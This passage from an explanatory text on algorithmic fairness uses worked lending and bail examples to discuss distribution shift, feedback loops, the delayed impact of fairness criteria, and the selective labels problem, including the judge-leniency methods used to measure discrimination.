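The limit is also hard to choose. Ehyaei and colleagues set the distance to 0.01 in their main comparison, but a lender can't tell from what it knows about a recession whether 0.01 is large or small. A limit on the change in base rates is easier to judge, since a lender can look at how far repayment fell in earlier downturns. Chen and colleagues argue that a fairness guarantee should always come with a bound on its robustness, much as a measurement comes with its uncertainty. Even a loose bound is informative if it shows that a rule could become much less fair after a plausible shift.

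### Checking the rule in use

Each remedy depends on an assumption about the shift, so the lender also has to keep checking whether that assumption holds. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will operate, running the model there without acting on its predictions, and monitoring its fairness after deployment. A lender entering a new region could measure acceptance rates immediately in such a trial, but it would learn about repayment only later, from the loans it went on to make.

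Comparing early and late measurements can help the lender identify what kind of shift has occurred. In the recession example, the lender could estimate B's base rate from B's acceptance rate and use that estimate to predict how many accepted applicants will repay.

| | Scores follow ability to repay | Scores unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| B's acceptance rate | 32% | 44% |
| Base rate the lender infers | 20% | 40% |
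| Repayment it predicts among accepted applicants | 50% | 73% |
| Repayment it later observes | 50% | 36% |

If the prediction matches what borrowers do, label shift is a reasonable description and the lender can keep using its old error rates. A large discrepancy means the scores no longer mean what the lender assumed. The lender discovers this only after the loans have had time to fail, and by then it may have made many more loans.

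## Decisions that change people's later prospects

A loan changes the prospects of the person who receives it. A borrower who repays usually gets a higher credit score and finds the next loan easier to get, while one who defaults may be unable to borrow for years. Similarly, a new employee gains experience that a rejected candidate does not. These changes come after the decision, unlike the effort applicants make in anticipation of it.

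### Five kinds of feedback loop

A feedback loop exists when a decision affects the people or data that later decisions depend on. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* distinguishes five kinds, and lending can produce all of them at once.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A loan pays for training that leads to a better job |
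| Outcome | Whether the predicted event happens | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Sampling | Who applies | Rejected applicants stop applying |
| Feature | What the lender observes about a person | A default lowers the borrower's credit score |
| Model | The data used to retrain the model | Only accepted applicants add repayment records |

The individual and outcome loops change people's lives, and the sampling loop changes which people the lender meets. The model loop changes only the data. The feature loop lies in between, because a person's score can fall even if their ability to repay has not, and the lower score may still keep them from getting their next loan.

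Feedback can also reduce bias. In one simulation from the same work, a recommender system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the system recorded what people clicked on, the error shrank to almost zero. Similarly, in lending, an applicant whose credit score is too low can raise it by repaying a loan, but only if the lender approves the loan despite the score.

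### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending and its effect on borrowers' scores. An applicant's score determines p, the chance that they would repay. In their simulations, repayment raises the score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and rejection leaves it unchanged. The expected change for an accepted applicant is therefore

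75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is zero when p is 2/3. If the lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, its expected profit is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

so it breaks even when p is 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 |
| 40% | −60 | −2 |

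A lender that maximises profit rejects everyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%, including people between 67% and 80%, whose credit scores would rise on average if they got a loan. If a fairness criterion makes the lender accept people with a 60% chance of repaying, those people's scores fall by 15 points on average.

Liu and colleagues assume that the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does, because a default costs the lender the amount it lent and a repayment earns it only the interest. If so, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption can fail for expensive credit. A lender that charges enough to earn as much from a repayment as it loses from a default breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, and its loans to people with a 50% to 67% chance of repaying would lower their scores on average.

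A loan's effect on an individual's score can also differ from the average effect. Of ten borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying, about six gain 75 points and four lose 150. Some applicants would accept those odds, and it isn't obvious that a lender should refuse those applicants to protect their scores. Liu and colleagues leave the variation between individuals to future work.

### The outcome curve

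The outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the lender accepts a larger share of the group, starting with the safest applicants. Suppose group B consists of four bands.

| Share of B | Chance of repaying | Average change in B's scores if the lender accepts this band and those above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 20% | 70% | +12 |
| 20% | 60% | +9 |
| 40% | 40% | −15 |

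B's average score rises most when the lender accepts 40% of the group. A lender that maximises profit without any fairness criterion accepts only the top 20%, which raises the average by 10.5 points. Accepting between 20% and 50% raises it by more. Between 50% and 75%, the average still rises, but by less than 10.5 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 75% it stays the same, and above that it falls, which they call active harm.

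Now suppose 80% of group A have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Without a fairness criterion, the lender accepts 80% of A and 20% of B. If it must satisfy a criterion, it does so in the most profitable way, which depends on the groups' relative sizes.

| B's share of all applicants | B accepted under demographic parity | Change in B's scores | B accepted under equal opportunity | Change in B's scores |
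|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | −3 | 85% | −6 |
| 15% | 80% | −3 | 60% | +9 |
| 25% | 60% | +9 | 60% | +9 |
| 40% | 40% | +12 | 40% | +12 |

When B is small, the lender loses less by making bad loans to B than by rejecting good applicants in A. Under demographic parity it therefore accepts 80% of both groups, and B's average score falls. When B makes up 40% of applicants, those bad loans would cost more, so the lender accepts 40% of each group. This rate is best for B's average score but halves A's acceptance rate.

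Equal opportunity does better than demographic parity when B makes up 15% of applicants and worse when it makes up 10%. Liu and colleagues found that neither criterion is better in general. They found equal opportunity safer in some cases, such as when B's score distribution is the other group's shifted down by a fixed amount and repayment rises linearly with the score.

Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, B. Suppose 30% of B have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while 60% of A have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. Without a fairness criterion, the lender accepts only the likelier repayers in each group, which includes 89% of the people in B who would repay but only 66% of those in A. If the groups are equally large, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut B's acceptance rate from 30% to 22%. Demographic parity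 cannot reduce lending to B when the lender would otherwise accept a larger share of A.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a loss of 4 per default, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. With a loss of 10, neither criterion caused active harm. Liu and colleagues took the distribution of scores and the default rates from the data, but assumed the lender's losses and the score changes of +75 and −150.

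The case for a fairness criterion is stronger if the lender underestimates B's chances of repaying. An applicant rated at 60% whose true chance is 70% gains 7.5 points on average from a loan, whereas the lender's estimate implies a loss of 15. Liu and colleagues also propose a more direct approach, in which the lender maximises the rise in B's scores subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would accept 40% of B and lose 0.1 in profit per applicant from B. Both this approach and any claim that a fairness criterion helps require knowing how loans affect scores.

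### When a fairer rule also benefits the lender

When borrowers return for another loan, the lender's first decision affects its later profit. A first loan to an applicant from B with exactly an 80% chance of repaying earns the lender nothing on average. If the applicant repays and their chance rises to 86%, a second loan has an expected profit of 0.3. If they default, the lender can reject them next time and lose nothing more. Accepting them at first therefore adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the lender's expected profit in the next round, while rejecting them adds nothing.

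In the simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, a fairer rule could benefit both lender and borrowers. Their main condition is that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had rejected them. When rejections cost the lender nothing, it is enough that repaying one loan makes a borrower at all more likely to repay the next.

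The result also depends on what counts as fair. In the simulations, which had 500,000 applicants, the lender earned 1 on each repayment and lost 5 on each default. Under a Rawlsian standard, based only on the worse-off group, the most profitable rule on the original data had a threshold of about 655 for Black applicants. Every rule with a threshold for them between about 580 and 655 was worse than some fairer rule, and the threshold for white applicants hardly moved. An egalitarian standard, based on the gap between groups, also led the lender to raise the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700. The lost business outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, so the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

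Both sets of results cover only the second round, so they leave out the lender's first-round losses on applicants below its break-even point. Those losses could be considerable if the lender lowers the threshold by 75 points.

A lender can also gain from borrowers becoming less qualified. Suppose it measures its performance by accuracy, so that rejecting someone who would have repaid counts as an error. Rejecting an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying is a mistake 45% of the time. If that applicant receives a loan, defaults and drops to a 10% chance, rejecting them later is a mistake only 10% of the time. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repayment left scores unchanged and default lowered them by 150 points. Accuracy improved as the rules became fairer, while the average qualification of Black applicants fell. A lender that measured profit on its loans saw no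 such improvement.

### What happens over many rounds

A criterion that holds in every round can still fail over the whole period. D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds in a 2020 simulation study. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes one of the study's results as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in every part of the data disappears in the total. Suppose the lender accepts 50% of repayers from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If A has 100 repaying applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the lender accepts 80% of them overall. If B has 300 in the first year and 100 in the second, it accepts 60%. Equal opportunity holds in each year, but over the two years B's repayers are less likely to get a loan.

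The long-run effect on qualifications depends on how people respond to being accepted. Suppose those who get a loan have a 70% chance of being qualified in the next round, and those who don't have a 40% chance. Raising B's acceptance rate from 30% to 50% then increases B's qualified share from 49% to 55%. If acceptance instead makes people complacent and the two chances are reversed, the same policy lowers the share from 61% to 55%. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that fairness constraints help only when the first effect, the "leg-up", outweighs the second, the "lack of motivation". When the second is stronger, they recommend combining the constraint with measures that counteract it.

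Gaps can persist even if the lender applies one threshold to everyone and the groups differ only in where they start. Raab and Liu, in *Unintended Selection*, model isolated communities whose members copy successful neighbours. If qualifying spreads with strength W₁ and not qualifying with strength W₀, a group's share of qualified people s changes from one round to the next according to

s′/(1 − s′) = (W₁/W₀) × s/(1 − s)

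Both groups face the same threshold, so W₁/W₀ is the same for both, and the ratio between their odds of being qualified never changes. Suppose 80% of A and 50% of B are qualified at first, which gives odds of 4 and 1. If both odds halve before the process settles, 67% of A and 33% of B are qualified, and the gap has grown from 30 to 33 percentage points. The gap would close only if everyone in both groups became qualified, or nobody did. Raab and Liu designed a policy that monitors the gap and treats the groups differently until it closes, but the policy violates equalized odds until then.

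### Gaps that begin by chance

A gap can appear even between groups that start out the same. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies two equally large groups competing for college places over many generations. The college admits qualified people first and treats the groups equally, so equalized odds holds in every generation. Each graduate has probability p of being qualified in the next generation, while a qualified person who isn't admitted has a much smaller probability. Unqualified people who aren't admitted stay unqualified.

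On average, the groups converge. If the college has room for 30% of the population and p is 0.9, the qualified share of each group settles at 27%. But chance still creates gaps between the groups, especially when they are small. With ten people per group and places for a tenth of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations was often almost as large as if every qualified person belonged to the same group.

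These gaps close slowly when college is very effective. Near the long-run average, a gap shrinks by about 14% per generation when p is 0.9, so it halves in about five generations. When p is 0.99, it takes about 48 generations to halve, because a college place almost guarantees staying qualified and the group with more places tends to keep them.

A second version gives members of the leading group who miss out on college a slightly better chance of being qualified anyway, for instance through friends who can offer them jobs. This makes the gap permanent. If the advantage is three percentage points, and nobody can stay qualified without either it or college, the qualified share settles at about 35% in the leading group and 20% in the trailing group. If the advantage is above 15 points, the trailing group eventually has no qualified members and no college places. Pokharel and colleagues conclude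 that reaching demographic parity isn't enough for lasting fairness, because a gap can reappear after an institution has closed it.

### People who stop applying

Rejected applicants may give up, and people may abandon a product that works badly for them. Hashimoto and colleagues showed in 2018 how this can remove a minority from a system's data. Suppose a speech recogniser has one setting, which ranges from 0 (best for group A's accents) to 1 (best for group B's). The error rate for each group is the square of the distance between the setting and that group's best value. Each month the developer chooses the setting with the lowest average error among current users, and then each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate.

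| Month | Users from A | Users from B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 16% | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 504 | 256 | 11% | 44% | 22% |
| 3 | 447 | 143 | 6% | 57% | 18% |
| 4 | 420 | 61 | 2% | 76% | 11% |
| 5 | 414 | 15 | 0% | 93% | 3% |

The average error falls every month, so the developer sees steady improvement, although the product has become almost useless to group B. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed minimising the error of the worst-served users instead. In this example, the developer would then choose a setting of 0.5 every month, which would give both groups an error rate of 25% and keep B at 40% of the users.

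Equal opportunity can also hide such a loss. Suppose the lender accepts 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and then half of those applicants in group B stop applying. The lender still satisfies equal opportunity if it accepts 80% of those who remain, but only 40% of the original applicants in B who would repay now get a loan.

*Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues) simulates applicants who drop out after repeated unjust denials or after seeing what happened to their peers. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) introduces a lending simulator in which past approvals affect who applies next. When the lender aimed for equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed for equal average wealth, nearly everyone received a loan, the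 wealth gap closed and the lender kept two thirds of its maximum profit. But Palit and colleagues assume that a default costs the borrower nothing, which makes generous lending look safer than it may be.

### An experiment with rejected applicants

These models assume the effects of loans. Measuring those effects requires comparing similar people who did and did not get a loan, which *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) did in South Africa. A consumer lender there reconsidered a randomly chosen subset of the applicants it had narrowly rejected, and the researchers later surveyed both the reconsidered applicants and the rest. On average, access to a loan left people better off on a range of outcomes, including employment and food consumption, though it also raised their stress. People benefited even though the loans were short and carried very high interest rates, which critics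 would expect to trap borrowers in debt. There was also some evidence that the extra loans were profitable for the lender.

The result is evidence against a general presumption that lending to marginal applicants harms them, but it doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. In their model, people just below the lender's break-even point also gain from a loan, and only those further below it are harmed. The experiment supports their assumption that the lender is stricter than the borrower's interests require, even for expensive credit, where the assumption seemed most doubtful. It doesn't show what would happen if a fairness criterion made the lender approve applicants well below its usual threshold. Karlan and Zinman also measured living conditions over a fairly short period, whereas the model tracks credit scores, and a borrower might gain on one and lose on the other.

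### Whether the conclusions depend too much on the assumptions

Critics can reasonably object that a model of delayed effects just reproduces its author's assumptions. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and repayment always adds 75 points.

| Effect of a default | Effect of a rejection | Result of a loan, compared with rejection | Loans help on average above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −150 | 0 | −15 | 67% |
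| −150 | −50 | +35 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | +45 | 0% |

The first row uses Liu and colleagues' assumptions, and the second uses those of Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulations. The third follows Palit and colleagues in making default harmless to the borrower, though their simulator measures wealth instead of scores. The same loan is harmful in the first row and helpful in the other two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. That is plausible for the score, but less so for the wider effects on someone who needed the money to keep a car and a job.

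The long-term gap between groups depends on the shape of people's responses to decisions as well as the size. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes giving rejected people in each group an equal chance of being accepted after a limited effort. When the formula for effort was changed so that rejected people improved less, this criterion still reduced the long-term gap in one example, but three other fairness criteria increased it.

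One response is to test many assumptions instead of relying on one set. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a system under many combinations of conditions and design choices, and estimates which of them most affect fairness over time. In its lending example, the lender's costs and profits mattered as well as the rule it chose. Such estimates can show a lender which quantities it most needs to measure. However, they depend on the simulated environment being realistic. *FairSense* took its environments from earlier studies, so its tests would not reveal a mistake that those studies share.

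Ignoring delayed effects is also an assumption. A lender that chooses demographic parity because it will help group B is relying on a belief about how loans affect people, even if it never states that belief. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) argue that institutions should state their ethical goal, the metric they will use and the effects they expect, so that others can dispute each of them. A lender might aim to equalise wealth, use acceptance rates as its metric and expect loans to raise borrowers' incomes. An economist could then dispute the expected effect on incomes without rejecting the goal of equalising wealth.

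This reply justifies building the models, but not trusting any particular forecast from them. The finding that demographic parity harmed Black borrowers holds for one set of assumed score changes and lending losses. The more general finding, that a criterion's effect depends on how far down the score range the lender must go and what a loan does to people there, holds in all three rows of the table. Palit and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to test long-term harm in practice, because that would mean using rules one expects to fail. The South African experiment avoided this problem by offering loans to people just below the threshold, who there was reason to think might benefit. A lender could measure the effect of loans in each group in the same way and lower its threshold in small steps for as long as borrowers gained.

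## Outcomes known only for the people accepted

The lender's test on 1,300 past applicants treated the outcomes of rejected applicants as known, but no real lender has them.

In the selective labels problem, an institution observes the outcome only for people who received one of the possible decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

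| Setting | Decision that reveals the outcome | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | The lender grants a loan | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Bail | The judge releases the defendant | Whether detained defendants would have fled or committed a crime |
| Hiring | The employer makes a hire | How well rejected candidates would have worked |
| Medicine | The doctor orders a test | Whether untested patients have the disease |

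Institutions therefore get an incomplete view of their own mistakes. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not when it has refused someone who would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* (2025) suggests that this may make decision-makers harsher. The missing outcomes also make new systems hard to evaluate because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

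The problem arises even if the lender decides only once and nobody reacts to its rule.

### Hidden outcomes and outcomes that never happen

A later test could show whether an untested patient has the disease, but a rejected applicant has no repayment to discover because the loan was never made. Whether the applicant would have repaid may depend on the loan's terms. The same person might repay $1,000 at 5% interest and default on $10,000 at 30%, so a lender has to specify the loan before it can count the good applicants it turned away.

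*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers both cases with the same mathematics, but in practice they differ in what it takes to learn a missing outcome. A hospital can test some of the patients its doctors chose not to test, whereas a lender has to lend the money and risk losing it, and a court has to release the defendant.

### What past decision-makers knew

Suppose 200 applicants have a credit score of 650. Loan officers accept 100 of them, and 10 of those default. Whether this 10% default rate is a good estimate for the other 100 depends on how the officers chose whom to accept.

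If the officers chose by something unrelated to repayment, such as whose file arrived first, about 10% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted too. Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random, meaning that acceptance carries no further information about the outcome once the recorded features are known. But if the officers interviewed people and turned away those whose jobs sounded insecure, perhaps 30% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The true default rate at that score would then be 20%, twice the rate in the lender's records. If the officers turned people away for their accents, the rejected applicants might have been at least as reliable as the accepted ones. The lender's records would be the same in all three cases.

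Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, consider the missing-at-random assumption reasonable when decision-makers had no information beyond the data. They also describe how it can fail in lending even when no applicants are interviewed. Some approved applicants borrow elsewhere, and if the more creditworthy ones get better offers, the lender's own borrowers are riskier than expected from their files. This bias would remain if the lender automated its decisions.

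A correction also needs some accepted applicants of every kind. If every officer rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, there are no repayment records for those applicants to reweight, even if the officers used only the information in the file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail on selective labels even when no relevant factors are missing from the data.

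### What the records establish without assumptions

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. The lender accepts 600 from A and 400 from B, and 10% of the accepted applicants in each group default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 540 | 360 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 60 | 40 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 400 | 600 |
| Default rate if the lender had accepted everyone | 6% to 46% | 4% to 64% |
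| True positive rate | 57% to 100% | 37.5% to 100% |

The ranges come from the two extreme possibilities. If all 400 of A's rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate in A is 60 out of 1,000, and the lender accepted 540 of 940 good applicants, or 57%. If all 400 would have defaulted, the default rate is 460 out of 1,000, and the lender accepted every good applicant.

The gap in true positive rates could therefore be anything from 43 percentage points in B's favour to 62.5 points in A's, so the lender can't tell which group its rule treats worse under equal opportunity. It does know that demographic parity fails by 20 points and that predictive parity holds exactly, since neither depends on the rejected applicants' outcomes. But predictive parity might not hold under a new rule that accepts people the old one refused.

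The range of possible default rates in each group is as wide as the share of people rejected, here 40 percentage points in A and 60 in B, and collecting more applications does not narrow it. The lender therefore knows less about the default rate in B, the group it rejects more often.

An auditor can conclude that the rule disadvantages B by making the fairly mild assumption that rejected applicants in the two groups were about equally likely to repay. The auditor does not need to know how likely that was, provided that some would have repaid. The two true positive rates are equal only if the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid is four ninths as large in B as in A. If half of A's rejected applicants would have repaid, for example, B does worse unless fewer than 22% of its own would have.

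### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long used reject inference, a set of techniques that estimate outcomes for rejected applicants and add them to the data. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes these techniques and the cruder option of treating accepted applicants as if they were the whole population. It found that most methods for training fair models offered no way to handle selective labels.

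The simplest imputation gives each rejected applicant the default rate of accepted applicants with the same features. The example has no features, so 10% of the rejected applicants in each group count as defaulters, and the estimated true positive rates are 60% and 40%, the same as the acceptance rates. Because imputation assumes that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones, it gives a single number, whereas the bounds gave a range. A more elaborate model can compare them more finely, but it still needs that assumption.

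*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using agreement among experts as another source of labels. If all the officers would reject a certain kind of applicant, the method fills in the outcome their decision implies, a default. This is sensible if they agree because they know something about risk, but if they share a prejudice, the labels will reflect that prejudice and a model trained on them will appear to confirm it. The paper suggests using the augmented data only for evaluation when nobody knows why the officers agree.

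A lender can also estimate a range instead of a single value. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) limit how far outcomes may differ between selected and unselected people with the same recorded features, and compute the range of results consistent with that limit. Suppose the lender is confident that rejected applicants are one to three times as risky as accepted ones. The rejected applicants' default rate is then between 10% and 30%. This puts the true positive rate between 60% and 66% in A and between 40% and 46% in B, so the rule disadvantages B across the whole range.

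The lender can calculate how wrong the limit would have to be to overturn this conclusion. If A's rejected applicants were no riskier than its accepted ones, B's would have to be six times as risky for the rates to match. The lender can't verify the limit from its own records, but people who know the business can at least debate whether a factor of six is believable.

### Finding a better rule anyway

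Sometimes an institution can show that one rule is better than another whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the fairness-accuracy frontier. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule can reduce one group's errors, or the gap between the groups, without making something else worse.

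Their test assumes that the existing rule was right about everyone whose outcome is missing, then looks for another rule that still does better. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender's algorithm recommends rejecting all those with short credit files, 100 in each group. In each group, officers overrule it for 70 of the 100, and 60 of those 70 repay. The algorithm was wrong about these 60 and right about the 10 who defaulted. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, it made 60 errors per 100, while accepting everyone with a short file would have made 40. Accepting them all reduces errors in both groups and raises their acceptance rates equally, so the gap in acceptance rates stays the same.

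If the officers had overruled the algorithm for only 40 people in each group, and 35 of them had repaid, the 60 unknown outcomes would have left the question unanswered. The method works best where human decisions have often differed from the rule being tested.

The question has some practical importance in American employment law, where a selection procedure with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. But without restrictions on how people were selected, the results cover only demographic parity and the overall error rate in each group. Liu, Molinari and Velez extend them to other measures, including equal opportunity, by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that everyone had some chance of selection. Their draft of October 2026 doesn't yet apply the method to real data.

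### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Differences between human decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose chance determines which of two loan officers handles an application. A strict officer accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 default. A lenient officer, with 1,000 similar applicants, accepts 800, and 120 default. To evaluate a model, the lender can proceed as follows:

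1. Take the 800 people the lenient officer accepted, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Have the model reject the 200 it considers riskiest, leaving 600.
3. Compare defaults among these 600 with defaults among the strict officer's 600.

If 80 of the 200 defaulted, 40 defaults remain, a third fewer than the strict officer had at the same acceptance rate. Lakkaraju and her colleagues call this approach contraction. It doesn't require anyone to guess an outcome, but it can only assess rules stricter than the lenient officer's. The 600 people have also passed her screening, including anything she noticed in an interview, so the result measures the officer and the model together.

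*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with bail judges, using the assignment of cases to judges among other strategies. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

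These large effects are the upper ends of simulated results. Contraction doesn't reveal how people jailed by even the lenient judges would have behaved if released, so simulating a policy that frees some of them requires further assumptions. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as whether a crime is violent, so the breakdown by crime category matters.

### Measuring discrimination in bail decisions

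Judges in New York City release 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants before trial. Whether this gap is discriminatory in the sense of equalized odds depends partly on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) examined this gap in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They measured disparate impact as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

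Their method relies on the fact that only one number is missing for each group. In lending terms,

true positive rate = (share of all applicants accepted and repaid) / (1 − default rate if everyone were accepted)

For group A, the lender knows the numerator, which is 54%. The default rate in the denominator could be anything from 6% to 46%, and this uncertainty produces the whole range from 57% to 100%.

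Outcomes from a more lenient officer narrow the bounds. Suppose the officer in the bounds example has a colleague who sees similar applicants. The colleague accepts 90% of applicants from A, and 16% of those accepted default. For B, the colleague accepts 80%, and 22% of those accepted default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate if everyone were accepted, from the colleague's loans | 14% to 24% | 18% to 38% |
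| First officer's true positive rate | 63% to 71% | 44% to 58% |
| Default rate extrapolated to full acceptance | 18% | 28% |
| First officer's true positive rate, by extrapolation | 66% | 50% |

The ranges for the two groups no longer overlap, which shows that the first officer treats good applicants from B worse. The extrapolated figures come from drawing a straight line through the two officers' results and extending it to an acceptance rate of 100%. Arnold and colleagues did the same with many judges in New York, extending the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

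Without using differences between judges, they could say only that misconduct risk was between 20% and 44% for white defendants and between 23% and 54% for Black defendants. A straight-line extrapolation gave estimates of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants, and a more flexible curve gave 34.6% and 43.6%. After adjustment for when and where each case was heard, the gap in release rates was 6.8 percentage points. Disparate impact explained 4.2 points of that gap with the flexible curve, which gave the most cautious result, and 5.4 points with the straight line.

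The finding of some disparate impact doesn't depend on the choice of curve. If white risk was 34.6%, Black risk would have had to be 51.6% to explain the whole gap. That difference of 17 percentage points is nearly twice the largest estimate. Bounds based on judges who release 90% of defendants, which require no extrapolation, put the disparate impact between four and seven points.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull have since applied the approach to algorithms. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, they found that a machine learning model recommended release for white defendants at a rate eight percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, although its training data didn't include race. Their 2024 paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traces such gaps to the model's inputs. If Black defendants have more prior convictions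 than white defendants who are equally likely to misbehave, a model that counts convictions will overstate Black defendants' relative risk.

The remedy is to estimate that difference from the variation between judges and subtract it from the input before training. In New York, this removed a 2.5-point gap in risk scores. It also reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%, because the method corrects for having learned only from released defendants. However, the adjustment explicitly uses race, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this could expose it to a legal challenge.

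### Whether judges provide a fair comparison

All these designs need judges to receive similar cases. In New York, a rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts, and most defendants appear shortly after arrest, so lawyers and police have little chance to pick a judge. Arnold and colleagues tested whether defendants' characteristics predicted the leniency of their judge and found no statistically significant relationship, although the result for Black defendants was fairly close to significance (p = 0.101). The designs also assume that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, which nobody can test directly. This is plausible for bail judges, whose involvement ends after one decision, but a loan officer who advises borrowers for years might well affect whether they repay through that advice.

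A more technical objection concerns monotonicity, the assumption that a harsher judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge would detain. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, shows that even a weaker version, which has to hold only on average across judges, can fail when judges differ in skill. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 defendants would misbehave if released. A skilled judge wrongly releases 10% of those who would misbehave and wrongly detains 10% of those who would not. For an unskilled judge, both error rates are 30%.

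| | Skilled judge | Unskilled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detained who would misbehave | 270 | 210 |
| Detained who would behave | 70 | 210 |
| Total detained | 340 | 420 |
| Misconduct rate among those released | 4.5% | 15.5% |

The unskilled judge looks harsher but detains fewer of the dangerous defendants. Mungan proves that average monotonicity fails whenever evidence is equally informative in both directions and judges have no strong presumption for or against detention. Estimates of detention's effects can then be badly wrong, and may even have the opposite sign from the true effect.

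How often this happens is uncertain, because each defendant normally sees only one judge. Mungan cites researchers who studied panels, where several judges vote on the same case. They found possible violations in about 4% to 11% of cases and argued that the resulting bias would be small. Those were criminal cases, in which a presumption of innocence may make judges more consistent, so the figure could be higher in other fields. For example, Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often.

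The objection is less serious for the methods described here than for studies of detention's effects. Contraction requires similar caseloads and known outcomes, but judges don't have to agree on who is dangerous. Arnold and colleagues don't assume monotonicity either, and their straight-line extrapolation allows for differences in skill that are unrelated to leniency. The extrapolation can fail completely when more lenient judges are also more skilled. A line through the two judges in the table would give a negative misconduct rate at full release, when the true rate is 30%. In the table, the more lenient judge has less misconduct among the people released, whereas in New York misconduct rose with leniency for both races. Such an extreme failure is therefore unlikely in New York, though a weaker link between skill and leniency could still bias the estimates.

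Many lenders apply one automated rule to everyone, so they have no lenient officers to learn from. They would have to create the variation themselves through exploration, by accepting some applicants they would normally refuse, as the South African lender did.

### Rules that are fair only to the accepted

A lender that enforces equal opportunity on its repayment records, without correcting for the missing outcomes, can make its rule less fair. Suppose groups A and B each have 400 applicants who would repay, with scores spread evenly from 50 to 90, and a given score means the same risk in both groups. Loan officers used to accept everyone from A, but only one in five applicants from B who scored below 70 and everyone from B who scored 70 or more. The records therefore contain 400 repayers from A and 240 from B.

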